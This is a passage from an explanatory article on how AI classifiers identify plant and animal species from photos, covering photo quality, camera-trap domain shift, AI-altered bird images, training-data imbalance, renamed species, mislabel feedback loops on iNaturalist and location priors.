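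Flowers and fruit made the biggest difference to accuracy. Across all plants, Flora Incognita was 8.9 percentage points more accurate on photos that showed them, and iNaturalist was 17.1 points more accurate. For grasses, sedges and rushes, the gains were 32.5 and 50.1 points. But 74% of the photos of these plants showed only leaves and stems, partly because the grassland sites got less than half their usual rain that season and few plants flowered. The figures imply that, for this group, iNaturalist was right on roughly 19% of photos without flowers or fruit and 69% of those with them, and Flora Incognita on about 45% and 77%. Even a sharp photo of a sedge can therefore be hard to identify if it shows only leaves.

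The researchers also rated each photo as low, average or high quality, based on its clarity, focus, lighting and exposure. iNaturalist was 15 to 23 points more accurate on high-quality photos than on the others. Flora Incognita did about as well on average-quality photos as on high-quality ones, and quality made a statistically clear difference only for herbs. Even in iNaturalist, photo quality had less effect on identifying grasses and their relatives than the presence of flowers did, with effect sizes of 0.2 for quality and 0.5 for flowers, on a scale where 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large.

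Background mattered little overall. When only the target species was in focus, identifications were 1.4 percentage points more accurate in Flora Incognita and 2 points more accurate in iNaturalist. Grasses were again the exception, with gains of 19.6 points in Flora Incognita and 9.4 in iNaturalist, though the iNaturalist gain could be due to chance. A blade of grass takes up a small part of the frame, and if other plants are equally sharp, the classifier may identify one of them instead.

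Wanigasinghe and colleagues do not settle why image quality mattered less in Flora Incognita than in iNaturalist, and their test couldn't, because the two apps differ in too many ways. Flora Incognita had about 16,000 taxa to choose from, all or mostly plants, while iNaturalist had about 90,000 from all kinds of life. With fewer similar taxa to choose from, an app has fewer ways to misidentify a blurred photo. Experts had checked Flora Incognita's training labels. The app's location model also uses soil, land cover and season, which blur doesn't affect.

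Part of the difference may come from the 209 photos that the researchers dropped for Flora Incognita alone. These were its least confident cases, and many were probably poor photos, so leaving them out removes failures that would otherwise have shown up as an effect of photo quality. Flora Incognita normally combines several views, but that can't explain the difference because each photo was scored separately here. Putting the 209 photos back and giving both apps the same list of plants would be a good first step toward explaining the difference.

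### Lost detail or unfamiliar photos?

Camera-trap images combine nearly every problem, including infrared, blur, distance, and animals halfway out of the frame. To measure the effect of these conditions, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026), in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, tested five models on 96 species, using clear photos from iNaturalist and images from six camera-trap collections. Each model had to choose among all 96 names, so guessing would be right about 1% of the time. Four were small vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion weights, which could run on a device in the field. The fifth was BioCLIP, an earlier version of the biology model in the previous section.

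| Model | Clear photos | Camera-trap images | Drop | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 39.2% | 22.8% | 16.3 points | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36.7% | 25.2% | 11.5 points | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56.5% | 34.2% | 22.3 points | 39% |
| Gemma3 4B | 30.5% | 18.2% | 12.3 points | 40% |
| BioCLIP | 89.0% | 71.0% | 18.0 points | 20% |

The researchers point out that BioCLIP fell by about as many points as the best vision-language model, and conclude that the drop comes from the images and not from a weakness of general-purpose models. That's fair when the drop is counted in points, but a model that starts at 30% can't lose 40 points. As a share of its correct answers, BioCLIP lost about half as much as most of the others. The smallest Qwen model's drop is partly a failure to answer, because it gave no usable answer to nearly half the camera-trap questions and these counted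 as errors. BioCLIP's score on clear photos may be slightly too high, since its training collection includes photos from iNaturalist.

Zhou and colleagues found similar drops for species, genus and family, and attribute them to generally poor legibility, since a dark smear is hard to place in any group. That is plausible, but the drops could also come from domain shift, a difference between the photos a model was trained on and those it is used on. The animal may be recognisable to a person, but in a kind of image that was rare in the model's training data. A badger in infrared, photographed from knee height with its head out of frame, looks little like the typical iNaturalist badger.

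Training on similar images can fix domain shift, but it can't restore detail that the images never captured. Researchers can therefore roughly separate the two problems by training a model on images from the same cameras and measuring how much its accuracy improves.

For *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) assembled images from 546 camera traps in 17 collections. Each trap had at least six months of images, which they divided into periods of about a month. Detection software cropped every image to the animal plus a margin. The researchers used the model BioCLIP 2 and gave it the list of species known from each site. They averaged accuracy over species, so that a rare animal counted as much as a common one.

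Without any training on the site, the model's accuracy averaged 84.3%, but it varied widely between traps. It exceeded 90% at 161 traps and was between 50% and 80% at another 162. Giving the model a list of each site's species helped a great deal. When the researchers gave it all 1,096 species names in the collection instead, its accuracy at ten sample traps fell from 82.5% to 37.8%.

At 20 traps chosen to cover the range of difficulty, training the model on each trap's labelled images so far made its results on the next month's images much worse.

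| Training on the site's own images | Average accuracy at 20 traps |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Ordinary training on past months, tested on the next | 53.2% |
| Adjusted training on past months, tested on the next | 82.2% |
| Adjusted training on images from the whole record | 90.4% |

Ordinary training failed partly because camera traps photograph whatever walks past. At a typical trap, the two most common species made up 71% of the images, and the two rarest had only about 49 images. The model learned to favour the common species and lost some of its earlier ability to identify the rest. The mix of animals, the vegetation and the light also changed from month to month.

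The adjusted training combined two techniques. One, called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains only a small set of added ones, which limits the damage. The other changes the softmax formula during training, so that the share for species i is

pᵢ = nᵢ exp(zᵢ) / (n₁ exp(z₁) + n₂ exp(z₂) + … + nₖ exp(zₖ))

where nᵢ is the number of training images of that species and k is the number of species. The counts already make the common species likely, so the network has less reason to raise their raw scores. In use, the counts drop out and the raw scores stand alone. Either technique by itself gained almost nothing, but the two together added about 4 points in a separate test at 20 traps.

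Training on the whole record scored 14.6 points higher than no training at the 20 traps. Training can't restore detail missing from a photo, so at least part of the original error was domain shift. The size of that part is less certain, because the test images came from the same cameras and months as the training images. The model could have learned some of the scenery, as the network that recognised the snails' springs did.

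At 72 of the 546 traps, even adjusted training on the whole record left the model worse than no training, mostly by less than 5 points. Jeon and colleagues examined 22 traps where the loss was larger. At 16 of them, the main cause was poor images in which a person had to look hard to find the animal. The other six had the biggest losses, and their training and test images differed sharply, for example mostly daytime in one set and mostly night-time in the other. A project that wants to fix its errors has to look at its photos to know which problem it has.

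### Cropping, several photos, brightening and training

Cropping the photo to the animal is the easiest remedy, and it clearly works for classifiers trained on cropped animals. *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) reported significantly better results from crops than from full frames. In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024), cropping raised top-1 accuracy by 10.3%, 5.2% and 10% on three collections of camera-trap images. *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026), which focused on detecting disease rather than identifying species, found that crops beat full frames even when the full frames were 896 pixels wide instead of 224. The crops gave each animal more pixels and removed forest that could mislead the network.

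*Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* reports that accuracy remained about 15% lower at new locations even when images were cropped to the animal, which suggests that the domain shift involves more than the background. *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024), a study of a large camera-trap collection, notes that small animals are still hard to classify.

Cropping did not help the small vision-language models. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the four models scored a pooled 31.7% on crops and 33.9% on full frames. The researchers suspect that a tight crop removes helpful surroundings. These models also learned mostly from whole scenes, and many accept larger images than a typical classifier, so they have less to gain from a crop.

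App users are still better off cropping a photo before they upload it. iNaturalist shrinks large photos on upload, and a user in the forum thread *Auto-crop images of animals (image computation)* recommends cropping first for that reason. Keeping an uncropped photo in the record also helps, because cropping can remove context, a concern raised in the same thread. An insect gall on a leaf, for example, is much easier to name if the viewer can tell what plant the leaf belongs to.

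Taking several photos helps too, if something combines them. The Alberta researchers used Flora Incognita's method, which averages each species' scores, as in the example of the Kraków butterfly:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here s₁ is the species' score from the first photo, and n is the number of photos. Each plant had two to eight photos, with a median of four. The researchers applied the formula to iNaturalist's scores themselves.

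| Plants | Flora Incognita, single photos | Flora Incognita, averaged | iNaturalist, single photos | iNaturalist, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasses, sedges and rushes | 53.3% | 57.4% | 31.9% | 45.9% |
| Herbs | 86.7% | 87.6% | 79.3% | 89.6% |
| Shrubs | 83.7% | 87.8% | 70.9% | 92.2% |
| Trees | 84.7% | 84.6% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Overall | 79.2% | 80.9% | 66.5% | 72.5% |

Oddly, iNaturalist's gain for every type of plant exceeds its overall gain of 6 points. The single-photo figures are based on photos and the averaged figures on plants, so the mix of plants can differ between them, and the overall gain is the safer number. Even so, averaging closed about half the gap between iNaturalist's and Flora Incognita's single-photo scores without a new model or new data.

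Averaging results across several photos, like averaging pixels, tends to cancel mistakes that differ from photo to photo but not mistakes that all the photos share. For example, if none of four photos of a sedge shows its flowers, averaging can't make up for the missing diagnostic feature.

Averaging scores across photos can also let several poor photos outweigh one good one. Suppose a picture of the flowering head gives the right sedge a score of 0.7 and a look-alike 0.2, while three pictures of leaves each give them 0.2 and 0.5. The right sedge averages 0.325 and the look-alike 0.425, so the look-alike ranks higher. Averaging lowered accuracy for 22 species in Flora Incognita and 19 in iNaturalist. Wanigasinghe and colleagues recommend a few informative views over as many as possible. Taking fewer photos also saves time. Photographing a plot took 69 minutes on average, while a botanist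 would have needed an estimated 10 to 20 minutes to survey it.

Camera traps often take bursts of images, and people compare the frames when one is unclear. *Paying Attention to Other Animal Detections Improves Camera Trap Classification Models* reports that most current models instead classify each cropped animal on its own, and it proposes a model that compares the animals across a sequence.

Brightening a dark photo doesn't improve its signal-to-noise ratio, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor. An ordinary photo file also has only 256 brightness levels per colour, and a very dark area might use ten of them, so strong brightening turns smooth shading into visible steps. Brightening still helps people, who can't make out faint differences near black on a screen. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) reports that an animal detector run over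 4.8 million images from Idaho found animals at night that reviewers would have missed without adjusting the exposure. Brightening might also help a classifier trained mainly on daylight photos, by making a dark photo more like its training photos.

Training on poor images addresses that mismatch directly. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) shows how classifiers without such training handle difficult British images, including partial views, infrared and motion blur. SpeciesNet, Google's camera-trap classifier, usually gave a correct but overly broad label, such as "bird", "mammal" or the deer family. DeepFaune, a model for European wildlife, twice named a species that is absent from Britain, once a raccoon and once a chamois. Two versions of DeepFaune retrained for the UK could name species where the original gave only a group, such as "squirrel". But both labelled a red squirrel as a grey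 one in all three images of a single sequence, which would be a serious mistake for a trap meant to catch only the invasive greys.

Some images are too poor to train on. If an image labelled "fox" contains no visible trace of a fox, training can only link the name to whatever else is in the frame. That is presumably what went wrong at the 16 traps with poor images. Jeon and colleagues think filtering out such images could help, but they did not test it. Research on plant photos supports filtering. *Bugs in Citizen-Science Data* describes software that removes photos that are badly composed or show people or several species, and reports that photo quality significantly affected how reliably existing models identified similar-looking plants. But a model trained only on tidy photos could still do badly on the photos users upload. A sensible rule is to keep any training photo from which an expert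 could identify the species without other information, even if it looks bad.

### When software invents the missing detail

Cropping and brightening a photo can't restore missing detail. Generative AI editing tools fill it in by guessing, and the detail they add can match another species.

In 2026 a record of a red-winged blackbird, a North American bird, appeared on iNaturalist from Brazil. It would have been the country's first, but reviewers found that the bird was an epaulet oriole, which is common there. The photographer had asked an AI tool to make the picture "look better", and the tool had added features of the blackbird, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*. Ryan's *The Creatures Born From Code* describes the mistake as innocent and says the image is now hidden from the database.

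Alexander Lees, a bird specialist at Manchester Metropolitan University, and colleagues, some of them iNaturalist staff, wrote about the danger in *Citizen science platforms must mitigate against the threat of generative AI* (2026), in the journal *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. They also recreated the error by giving Google's Gemini 3 a genuine photo of an epaulet oriole from Amazonian Brazil with the words "make this look better". The result was an almost perfect image of a red-winged blackbird, which belongs to a different genus. According to the figure caption, they expected the image to fool both expert ornithologists and image classifiers. eBird, the bird-recording platform of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, reprints the caption in its rules on photo editing.

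The error follows from how these tools work. Ordinary sharpening adjusts the pixels already in the photo. A generative tool produces a new picture that fits the old one and the instruction. A blurred photo is compatible with many sharp ones, and the tool tends towards those that resemble its training pictures. Roughly, the chance of a given sharp picture is

P(sharp picture | blurred photo) ∝ P(blurred photo | sharp picture) × P(sharp picture)

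where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right measures how well the sharp picture would explain the blurred photo. The second is how common such pictures are in training. If a blurred bird fits an oriole and a blackbird equally well, and the training pictures contain 50 blackbirds for every oriole, the blackbird wins 98% of the time. This is the problem of the rare look-alike again, except that the wrong answer comes out as feathers instead of a name.

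Red-winged blackbirds are common, easy to spot and popular with photographers, and photos of them far outnumber photos of epaulet orioles. Lees and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may have caused the error, according to *“国家级新纪录”，竟是AI修出来的鸟图* (2026), an article from the Chinese popular-science outlet Guokr. Editing tools also don't normally check which birds live where a photo was taken.

Guokr tried the tools on its own bird photos. Two of them added a head to a distant black kite that had been photographed from behind with its head out of sight. The head was angled as if the bird's underside faced the camera, while the wings still had the pattern of the back. When asked to bring out the eyes of a sooty-headed bulbul, which are dark brown, one tool made them yellow and another made them red. Telling the first tool the species improved the eyes, but the red patch under the bird's tail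 then spread down to its legs. Eye colour can be a diagnostic feature, so a wrong colour is worse than an eye left in shadow, because a reader of the original photo at least knows that the eye isn't visible.

Nobody knows how common such photos are. The Irish Examiner reports that users have flagged only about 1,400 of more than 610 million images on iNaturalist for AI use, or roughly one in 436,000. That is a minimum, because good edits escape notice. Lees and colleagues, quoted in Hawking's *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?* (2026), concede that many may go undetected. Lees told Ryan that over-processed real photos are probably much more common than wholly invented ones.

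eBird allows cropping, straightening, ordinary corrections to exposure and colour, and moderate sharpening. It bans AI "enhance" features and chatbot edits, and warns that AI noise reduction can add false detail even at default settings. Curators label photos that break the rules, and they hide the worst from public view. The rules matter for the apps as well as the archive, because the same photos train Merlin, the Cornell Lab's bird identification app.

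The false blackbird stood out because it was thousands of kilometres from its normal range. An edit that made one local bird look like another would not stand out in this way. In one of eBird's examples, an AI tool "enhanced" a photo of a grasshopper sparrow. The tool replaced the food in the bird's bill with a false lower bill and added a dark stripe beside the throat, a mark that many sparrows have but the grasshopper sparrow does not.

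## Species with few photos, recent names or wrong labels

A classifier can misidentify a species even from a sharp photo that shows the diagnostic feature, because its training data may include too few photos of that species or label some of them as another species.

### Why the well-photographed species wins

A few species have most of the photos in any large collection, and a network trained on it learns to favour their names, as in the example of the two identical species. When two species A and B do differ, the shares that give the lowest training error also depend on the photo:

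share of A / share of B = (how well the photo fits A / how well it fits B) × (training photos of A / training photos of B)

Suppose a sedge has 100 training photos and its look-alike has 2,000, and the leaves in a new photo are four times as typical of the sedge with fewer photos. The odds in favour of that sedge are 4 × 100/2,000 = 0.2, which gives it a probability of about 17% and the look-alike 83%. It would rank first only if the photo fit it more than 20 times as well as the look-alike.

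Favoring the sedge with more training photos makes sense if people photograph the two sedges in the same proportions as in the training set. It leads to errors in a marsh where the sedge with fewer training photos is the more common one.

Few photos also mean little variety. If all 100 show ripe plants from two sites, the network can't learn what the sedge looks like in May, or which of its traits stay the same at other sites.

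In *DivShift*, Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues ran a test that helps separate the two problems. They collected about 7.3 million iNaturalist images of 7,607 plant species from western North America, between Alaska and Baja California Sur. They trained one small network on all the research-grade photos and another on at most 300 per species, discarding the excess photos of 2,375 species. They then tested both networks on the same photos.

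| Species, by how often people photograph them | Named correctly, trained on all photos | Named correctly, at most 300 per species |
|---|---|---|
| Often | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| Sometimes | 50.4% | 52.5% |
| Rarely | 24.7% | 26.6% |

Each figure averages over species, so a species with ten test photos counts as much as one with a thousand. Capping the number of photos per species lowered the figure for common species by 16 points and raised it for rare ones by two. The cap left some imbalance, since 300 photos still outweigh 25, but the result suggests that bias toward common species is the smaller problem. Rare species mainly lack photos of their own, which removing other species' photos doesn't fix.

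General-purpose models are uneven in the same way, and some of the unevenness comes from text. Yu and colleagues asked LLaVA, a small open model, yes-or-no questions about bird species. It was right nearly 90% of the time for some species but only about 30% for others, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. After extra training with equal numbers of each species, it did well on all of them, so the birds it had got wrong weren't intrinsically hard to identify. The species names had hardly appeared in its original image training, and the researchers concluded that it had inherited much of its bias from its language half, which had learned far more about some birds than others. *Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark in which how well a model recognised a category correlated strongly with how often that category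 appeared in training.

### Places, seasons and photographers

Volunteers choose which plants to photograph, and they mostly go to places that are easy to reach. Wilderness makes up about 48% of the land in the states that Sierra and colleagues studied, but only 141,000 of the 7.3 million images came from it. Over 90% came from land that people have heavily modified.

To measure the effect, the researchers divided the images into two parts in several ways, trained a network on one part and tested it on both. They tested only species that the network had trained on, so a drop in accuracy can't be due to species missing from the training images.

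| Trained on photos from | Tested on photos from | Change in top-1 accuracy, compared with test photos of the same kind as the training photos |
|---|---|---|
| California | Nevada | −14.2 points |
| California | British Columbia | −29.1 points |
| British Columbia | Washington | −8.9 points |
| British Columbia | California | −29.1 points |
| Wilderness | Modified land | −35.3 points |
| Modified land | Wilderness | −11.3 points |
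| A spring recording event | The rest of the year | −17.9 points |
| The rest of the year | The spring event | +1.9 points |
| Casual users | Engaged users | −23.1 points |
| Engaged users | Casual users | +4.9 points |

Accuracy generally fell with distance from the training region. Some of the drop is domain shift in the plants and scenery, and some must come from the changed mix of species, since a network trained on Californian proportions will over-predict Californian plants in Canada. The measured drops are probably a little too large, because the researchers split the data by image. Photos of the same plant could therefore appear in both the training and test sets, which inflates the score in the training region.

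More training data can outweigh a mismatch between where the training and test photos were taken. The network trained on modified land had about 50 times as many research-grade images as the one trained on wilderness. On wilderness photos, it scored 66.5% for the most photographed species, against 34.8% for the wilderness network. The wilderness network did better only for the rarest species, scoring 18.1% against 10.8%.

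The season test is harder to interpret. The spring data came from the City Nature Challenge, a yearly competition held around the last weekend of April, when people try to record as many species as possible. The event captured more than half the species with under 6% of the observations, or about 62 per species against 589 for the rest of the year. A network trained on the spring data did badly in other seasons, but the cause may have been too few photos rather than the time of year.

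Sierra and colleagues suggest that developers consider discarding training photos from casual users, defined as those with fewer than 50 research-grade observations. A network trained on photos from engaged users, who have more than 1,000, did better than one trained on casual users' photos, even when tested on casual users' photos. The researchers attribute this to casual users taking worse pictures. The evidence is thin, because the engaged users also supplied 3.5 times as many research-grade images, and the researchers did not check whether adding the casual photos to the engaged ones does any harm. Beginners use these apps too, and a model that never trains on their photos may work less well for them.

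Stronger networks scored higher but did not close the gap. A more modern type of network trained on casual users' photos reached 79.0% on similar photos, but it too scored about 23 points lower on engaged users' photos.

The researchers compared these drops with a measure of how much the mix of species differs between two sets, which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for completely different ones. Every drop, as a fraction, was smaller than the difference in mix, which they take to mean that the biases do less harm than expected. But the comparison is weak evidence either way, because there is no reason why a difference of 0.3 in species mix should lower accuracy by 30 points.

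### Ten thousand photos of Colombian animals

The largest recent test of a general-purpose model on little-photographed species began in May 2026, when the community organisation Sembrandopaz set up camera traps in dry forest reserves in northern Colombia. It used ChatGPT for first identifications. ChatGPT misidentified a small marsupial as a mammal that doesn't live in Colombia, and it gave a porcupine an outdated name. The armadillo *Cabassous centralis*, also found in the reserves, has a long-established name, but few verified photos of it exist because it burrows and comes out at night.

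Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 10,000 research-grade iNaturalist photos of species that occur in Colombia, 2,000 each of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fishes. The prompt included the country but no other data, and it required a family, genus and species every time. If unsure, the model still had to give its best guess and lower its stated confidence.

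GPT-5.2 named the right species in 948 photos, or 9.5%. Its accuracy was 18.9% for reptiles, 17.2% for mammals, 4.5% for birds, 4.0% for fishes and 2.6% for amphibians.

The design lowered these figures. In each animal group, the sampling program picked one of the three largest orders at random, then a genus within it, then a species. A genus with one obscure frog was as likely to be picked as a genus with 20 well-known ones. Random iNaturalist records contain mostly familiar species, and iNaturalist's own classifier averaged 90.7% on them in 2024, according to iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!*. The tested model also had to name a species rather than stop at genus or family, so every doubtful photo became a probable error. The prompt could mislead the model because it placed the animal in Colombia, although the photo might come from anywhere in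 the species' range.

Even allowing for all this, 9.5% is surprisingly low. The 18 open models that Rayeed and colleagues tested averaged 12% on scientific names, though on different photos, and most of them are far smaller than GPT-5.2. Some of GPT-5.2's errors are also strange: in the median fish family, 18.8% of the misnamed photos were given the name of an animal that isn't a fish. Poor photos and unfamiliar species might explain that, but so might a fault in matching answers to photos. This is hard for outsiders to check, because Paez Salamanca has published the code but the list of the 10,000 photos is available only on request.

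Wrong labels on reference photos can't explain much of AI's difficulty with identification. iNaturalist estimates that 97% of its research-grade records are correctly identified, though the share is presumably lower for obscure species.

The study's main finding is that accuracy rose with the number of research-grade photo records that a species had worldwide, and fell for species described more recently. For each animal group, Paez Salamanca fitted the model

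ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁R + b₂D + b₃RD

where p is the chance of a correct species name, R is the logarithm of the species' photo records, D is the year of its formal description, and both are in standard deviations from the average. The last term lets the effect of photos depend on the year. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of a correct answer.

For mammals, an increase of one standard deviation in photo records multiplied the odds of a correct name by about 3, and a description date one standard deviation later multiplied them by 0.31. A mammal with a 17% chance of a correct name would have about a 38% chance with the extra photos, or 6% with the later date. Species with more photo records were identified more accurately in every group, though for amphibians the link was weak enough to be due to chance. After allowing for photo numbers, a recent description clearly mattered only for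 mammals and reptiles.

These links are less certain than you might expect from 2,000 mammal photos. The photos cover only 140 species, about 14 photos each, and all the photos of one species share the same record count and year, so the evidence is closer to 140 cases than to 2,000. This is one reason Paez Salamanca treats the tests as exploratory.

The study's summary also gives accuracy for poorly photographed species as 6% to 12% in most groups and 41% for mammals. These figures come from fitted curves that counted an answer fully if the model called its confidence high, half if medium and a quarter if low. They therefore can't be compared with the raw percentages, though the weighting doesn't explain the whole difference. The weighted average for each group has a ceiling even if every high-confidence answer was right and every low-confidence one was wrong.

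| Group | Correct, all photos | Highest possible weighted average | Fitted accuracy for poorly photographed species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 17.2% | 22.6% | 41.0% |
| Reptiles | 18.9% | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Birds | 4.5% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| Fishes | 4.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Amphibians | 2.6% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

The paper gives a fitted accuracy figure for each group at the number of records that 90% of species exceed, so the figures should describe species with few photos. If accuracy rises with the number of photos, those species should fall below their group's average. But in four of the five groups, the fitted figure is well above the highest possible average. These four figures would make more sense if they described the best-photographed species. Until someone resolves this, the direction of the trend is more reliable than the percentages.

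Paez Salamanca repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini and found similar patterns, with better accuracy for well-documented species. He told Kyoseva (2026), in *New study maps where AI species identification fails*, that switching to another AI model would not be enough to solve the problem. That may be right, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for Claude or Gemini, and one of them could show the same pattern while being right several times as often as the model tested first.

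GPT-5.2 was also several versions old when the study came out. The code for the other companies' models defaults to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on photos from existing collections. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 daily in late August 2026 on a little over 100 questions in 11 groups, one of them on naming birds. Ten or so questions on birds can't show how well a model identifies obscure frogs. To find out how much has changed, someone would need to run the newer models on the Colombian photos, with the option of giving only a genus.

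### When one species becomes several

The AI model gave the porcupine at the Colombian reserves an outdated name. The animal was *Coendou vossi*, which biologists described in 2025 after reviewing a group of similar animals that had been called *Coendou quichua*.

The error came from the names in the training data, not from poor image recognition. People had photographed the animal before 2025, but those photos, the field guides and the museum labels all used the older name, so a model trained on them gave that name. Sharper photos or a larger network would only increase the model's confidence in the old name.

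When a new species is described, someone has to review the old records and decide which belong to it. Some photos don't show the feature that separates the two species, so they can't be relabeled. Paez Salamanca points out that a new species may already have hundreds of photos under another name, which makes this lag different from a lack of photos. His measure, the year of description, reflects the lag only partly, because an old name can also change its meaning. If biologists split three new species from one named in 1850, the 1850 name covers fewer animals but still counts as old.

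When a species is split, the outdated name can hide the animals that conservationists care about most, because the newly named species often has a small range and the original species a large one. The same problem exists before a split is official. Some biologists argue that the resident and Bigg's killer whales of the North Pacific are separate species, with different ecology, genetics and conservation status. Identifying either as *Orcinus orca* is correct, but it doesn't tell conservation managers which of the two is in the photo.

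On iNaturalist, a new name needs its own 60 observations and 100 photos before the classifier can suggest it. Names that biologists have replaced drop out of the model at its next release. According to iNaturalist, this happened in 2022 to *Oceanodroma tethys*, the old name of a storm petrel. Monthly releases keep the model's names closer to the current ones.

Sometimes a single species appears in a model under two names. A contributor to the 2026 forum thread *When the CV has confidently mis-learned a species* ("CV" is iNaturalist's computer vision) describes two North American moths, *Euchlaena muzaria* and *Euchlaena obtusaria*, that are almost certainly one variable species. Both names are in the model, and the contributor thinks users attach them to photos more or less at random. Labels assigned that way give a classifier no real difference to learn.

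### How a wrong suggestion becomes a training label

If a user accepts an app's first suggestion for a photo when it is wrong, and another user trusts it and agrees, the record becomes research grade. The next model may then train on it, which would make that model slightly more likely to suggest the same wrong name for similar photos.

In *Once something is incorrectly in the CV model, there's no removing it*, a forum user reports that photos of the empty skins young cicadas leave on tree trunks were wrongly labelled *Hadoa texana* years ago. Enough of them entered the training data that the classifier has suggested that species for cicada skins ever since. Users keep accepting the suggestion, despite repeated clean-ups.

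Correcting iNaturalist's records helps its model less than one would expect. Another iNaturalist user explains that once any species in a genus qualifies for the label set, the model isn't trained on records identified only to that genus. So when a careful user moves a photo of a cicada skin from *Hadoa texana* back to its genus, the photo drops out of training instead of becoming an example of a skin that can't be identified to species.

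Suppose ten cicada species shed identical skins. One has 100 labelled photos and the other nine have 50 each, too few to be included in the training set. A skin chosen at random from these 550 photos belongs to the first species 18% of the time. But of the 550, the network trains only on the first species' 100 photos, so it minimizes its training error by assigning that species a probability near 100% for every such skin.

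Every label in that example is correct, and the same problem occurs with real moths. Adults of the banded tussock moth and the sycamore tussock moth look the same in photos, though their caterpillars differ. Only the banded moth lives in the far north of the range, so people there can identify adults by location. The banded moth also lives everywhere the sycamore moth does, so few sycamore adults are correctly labelled. Both species have enough caterpillar photos, thousands of them, to be included in the classifier, which labels adults as banded with a score above 99%, according to the thread on mis-learned species. One contributor there expects that no amount of relabelling will change this.

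Corrections work better when the right name is also in the label set. A photo moved from one included species to another stays in training, and it lowers the wrong name's score each time the network trains on it. For a long time the model called nearly every peat moss *Sphagnum squarrosum*. Users who identified other peat mosses eventually got several more species into the model, and it stopped making so many wrong suggestions. The model also used to misidentify the coast live oak, *Quercus agrifolia*, as a eucalyptus or a fig. One user added photos and checked about a tenth of the oak's roughly 60,000 records, and the suggestions slowly improved.

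Predictable errors are also easier to correct. In *New Computer Vision Model Released*, a user describes a species that was missing from the model and almost always recorded under the same wrong name. This made the misnamed records easy to find, and correcting them got the species into the next version.

The other way to stop a bad suggestion is to remove the name from the model. At each retraining, iNaturalist includes any name that has enough records, however many wrong ones users have removed. To remove the millipede *Narceus americanus*, which usually can't be told from a close relative in photos, one user moved about 10,000 records back to a group covering both species. Nearly all of them had to be moved, because 60 records are enough to keep a name in the model. Another identifier still names these millipedes to species at the edges of the range, where only one of the two occurs, so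 the name will presumably return if enough of these records build up.

Few people have time to correct these records. The moth *Clepsis peritana* has over 1,000 research-grade records and 3,000 unconfirmed ones in the northern United States and Canada, but photos can't separate it from a relative in southern and central Canada. The person who reports this considers it too much work to move all the records and advises others not to confirm any more. Single cases can be this large, but these counts don't show how common the loop is across the roughly 110,000 names.

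For several years, users have moved photos of pupae wrongly labelled as the moth *Dargida procinctus* back to broader groups. The classifier kept suggesting the species even though a user in *Seeking some insight on CV update frequency and how it works* could find only one research-grade pupa of it left, fewer than some similar moths have. The cause is unclear, but unconfirmed records can also enter training, which may be part of the reason.

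Successful corrections take time to reach users, and they reach the phone app's live camera later than the website. The export dates of other model versions suggest that the model the camera used until July 2026 had training data about a year and a half old by then.

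## How location and date narrow the choice

Two species that a classifier can't tell apart in photos may still live in different places. *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona, 2019) gives the example of the European toad and the spiny toad, which look much alike but tend to live in different parts of Europe. Phones usually attach coordinates and a date to each photo, so an app can use both without extra effort from the user.

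### Weighing the photo against the place

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior odds, gives the right weight for each clue. For a species s, a photo I and a place x,

P(s | I, x) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s | x)

The first term on the right measures how well the photo fits the species. The second is the species' share of the organisms that people record at that place. Suppose a photo is three times as typical of species A as of species B, but B is 20 times as common locally. The odds in favour of A are 3 × 1/20 = 3/20, so B is more likely even though the photo looks more like A, which has a probability of only 3/23, or 13%.

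A classifier doesn't produce the first term directly. Its shares also reflect how many training photos each species had, so an app should divide that out:

P(s | I, x) ∝ P(s | I) × P(s | x) / P(s)

Here P(s | I) is the classifier's share for the species and P(s) is how common the species is overall in the data. *OCELOT* (van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Google's location model, gives the rule in this form. Dividing by P(s) can matter a lot. The sedge with 100 training photos got a share of only 17%, although the leaves fitted it four times as well as they fitted its look-alike. In a marsh where that sedge is three times as common as the look-alike, multiplying the shares by local frequency alone raises its share to 38%, and also dividing by each species' number of training photos raises it to 92%. Mac Aodha and colleagues leave out the division because they assume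 that all species are equally common overall.

Photos of a species can differ somewhat from place to place, but both versions also assume that they don't. The S-shaped mark of *Bombus cryptarum*, for example, was more common among the Danish queens than the Irish ones. If a network has learned to associate snow with wolves, its image score already contains some information about the place, so multiplying it by a location score counts that information twice.

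### Learning a map from sightings alone

The local frequency is the harder term to estimate because people upload what they find and rarely record what they looked for but didn't find. The number of records at a place therefore depends on both how common the species is there and how much people look. A count of zero can mean that the habitat is unsuitable or that nobody has visited.

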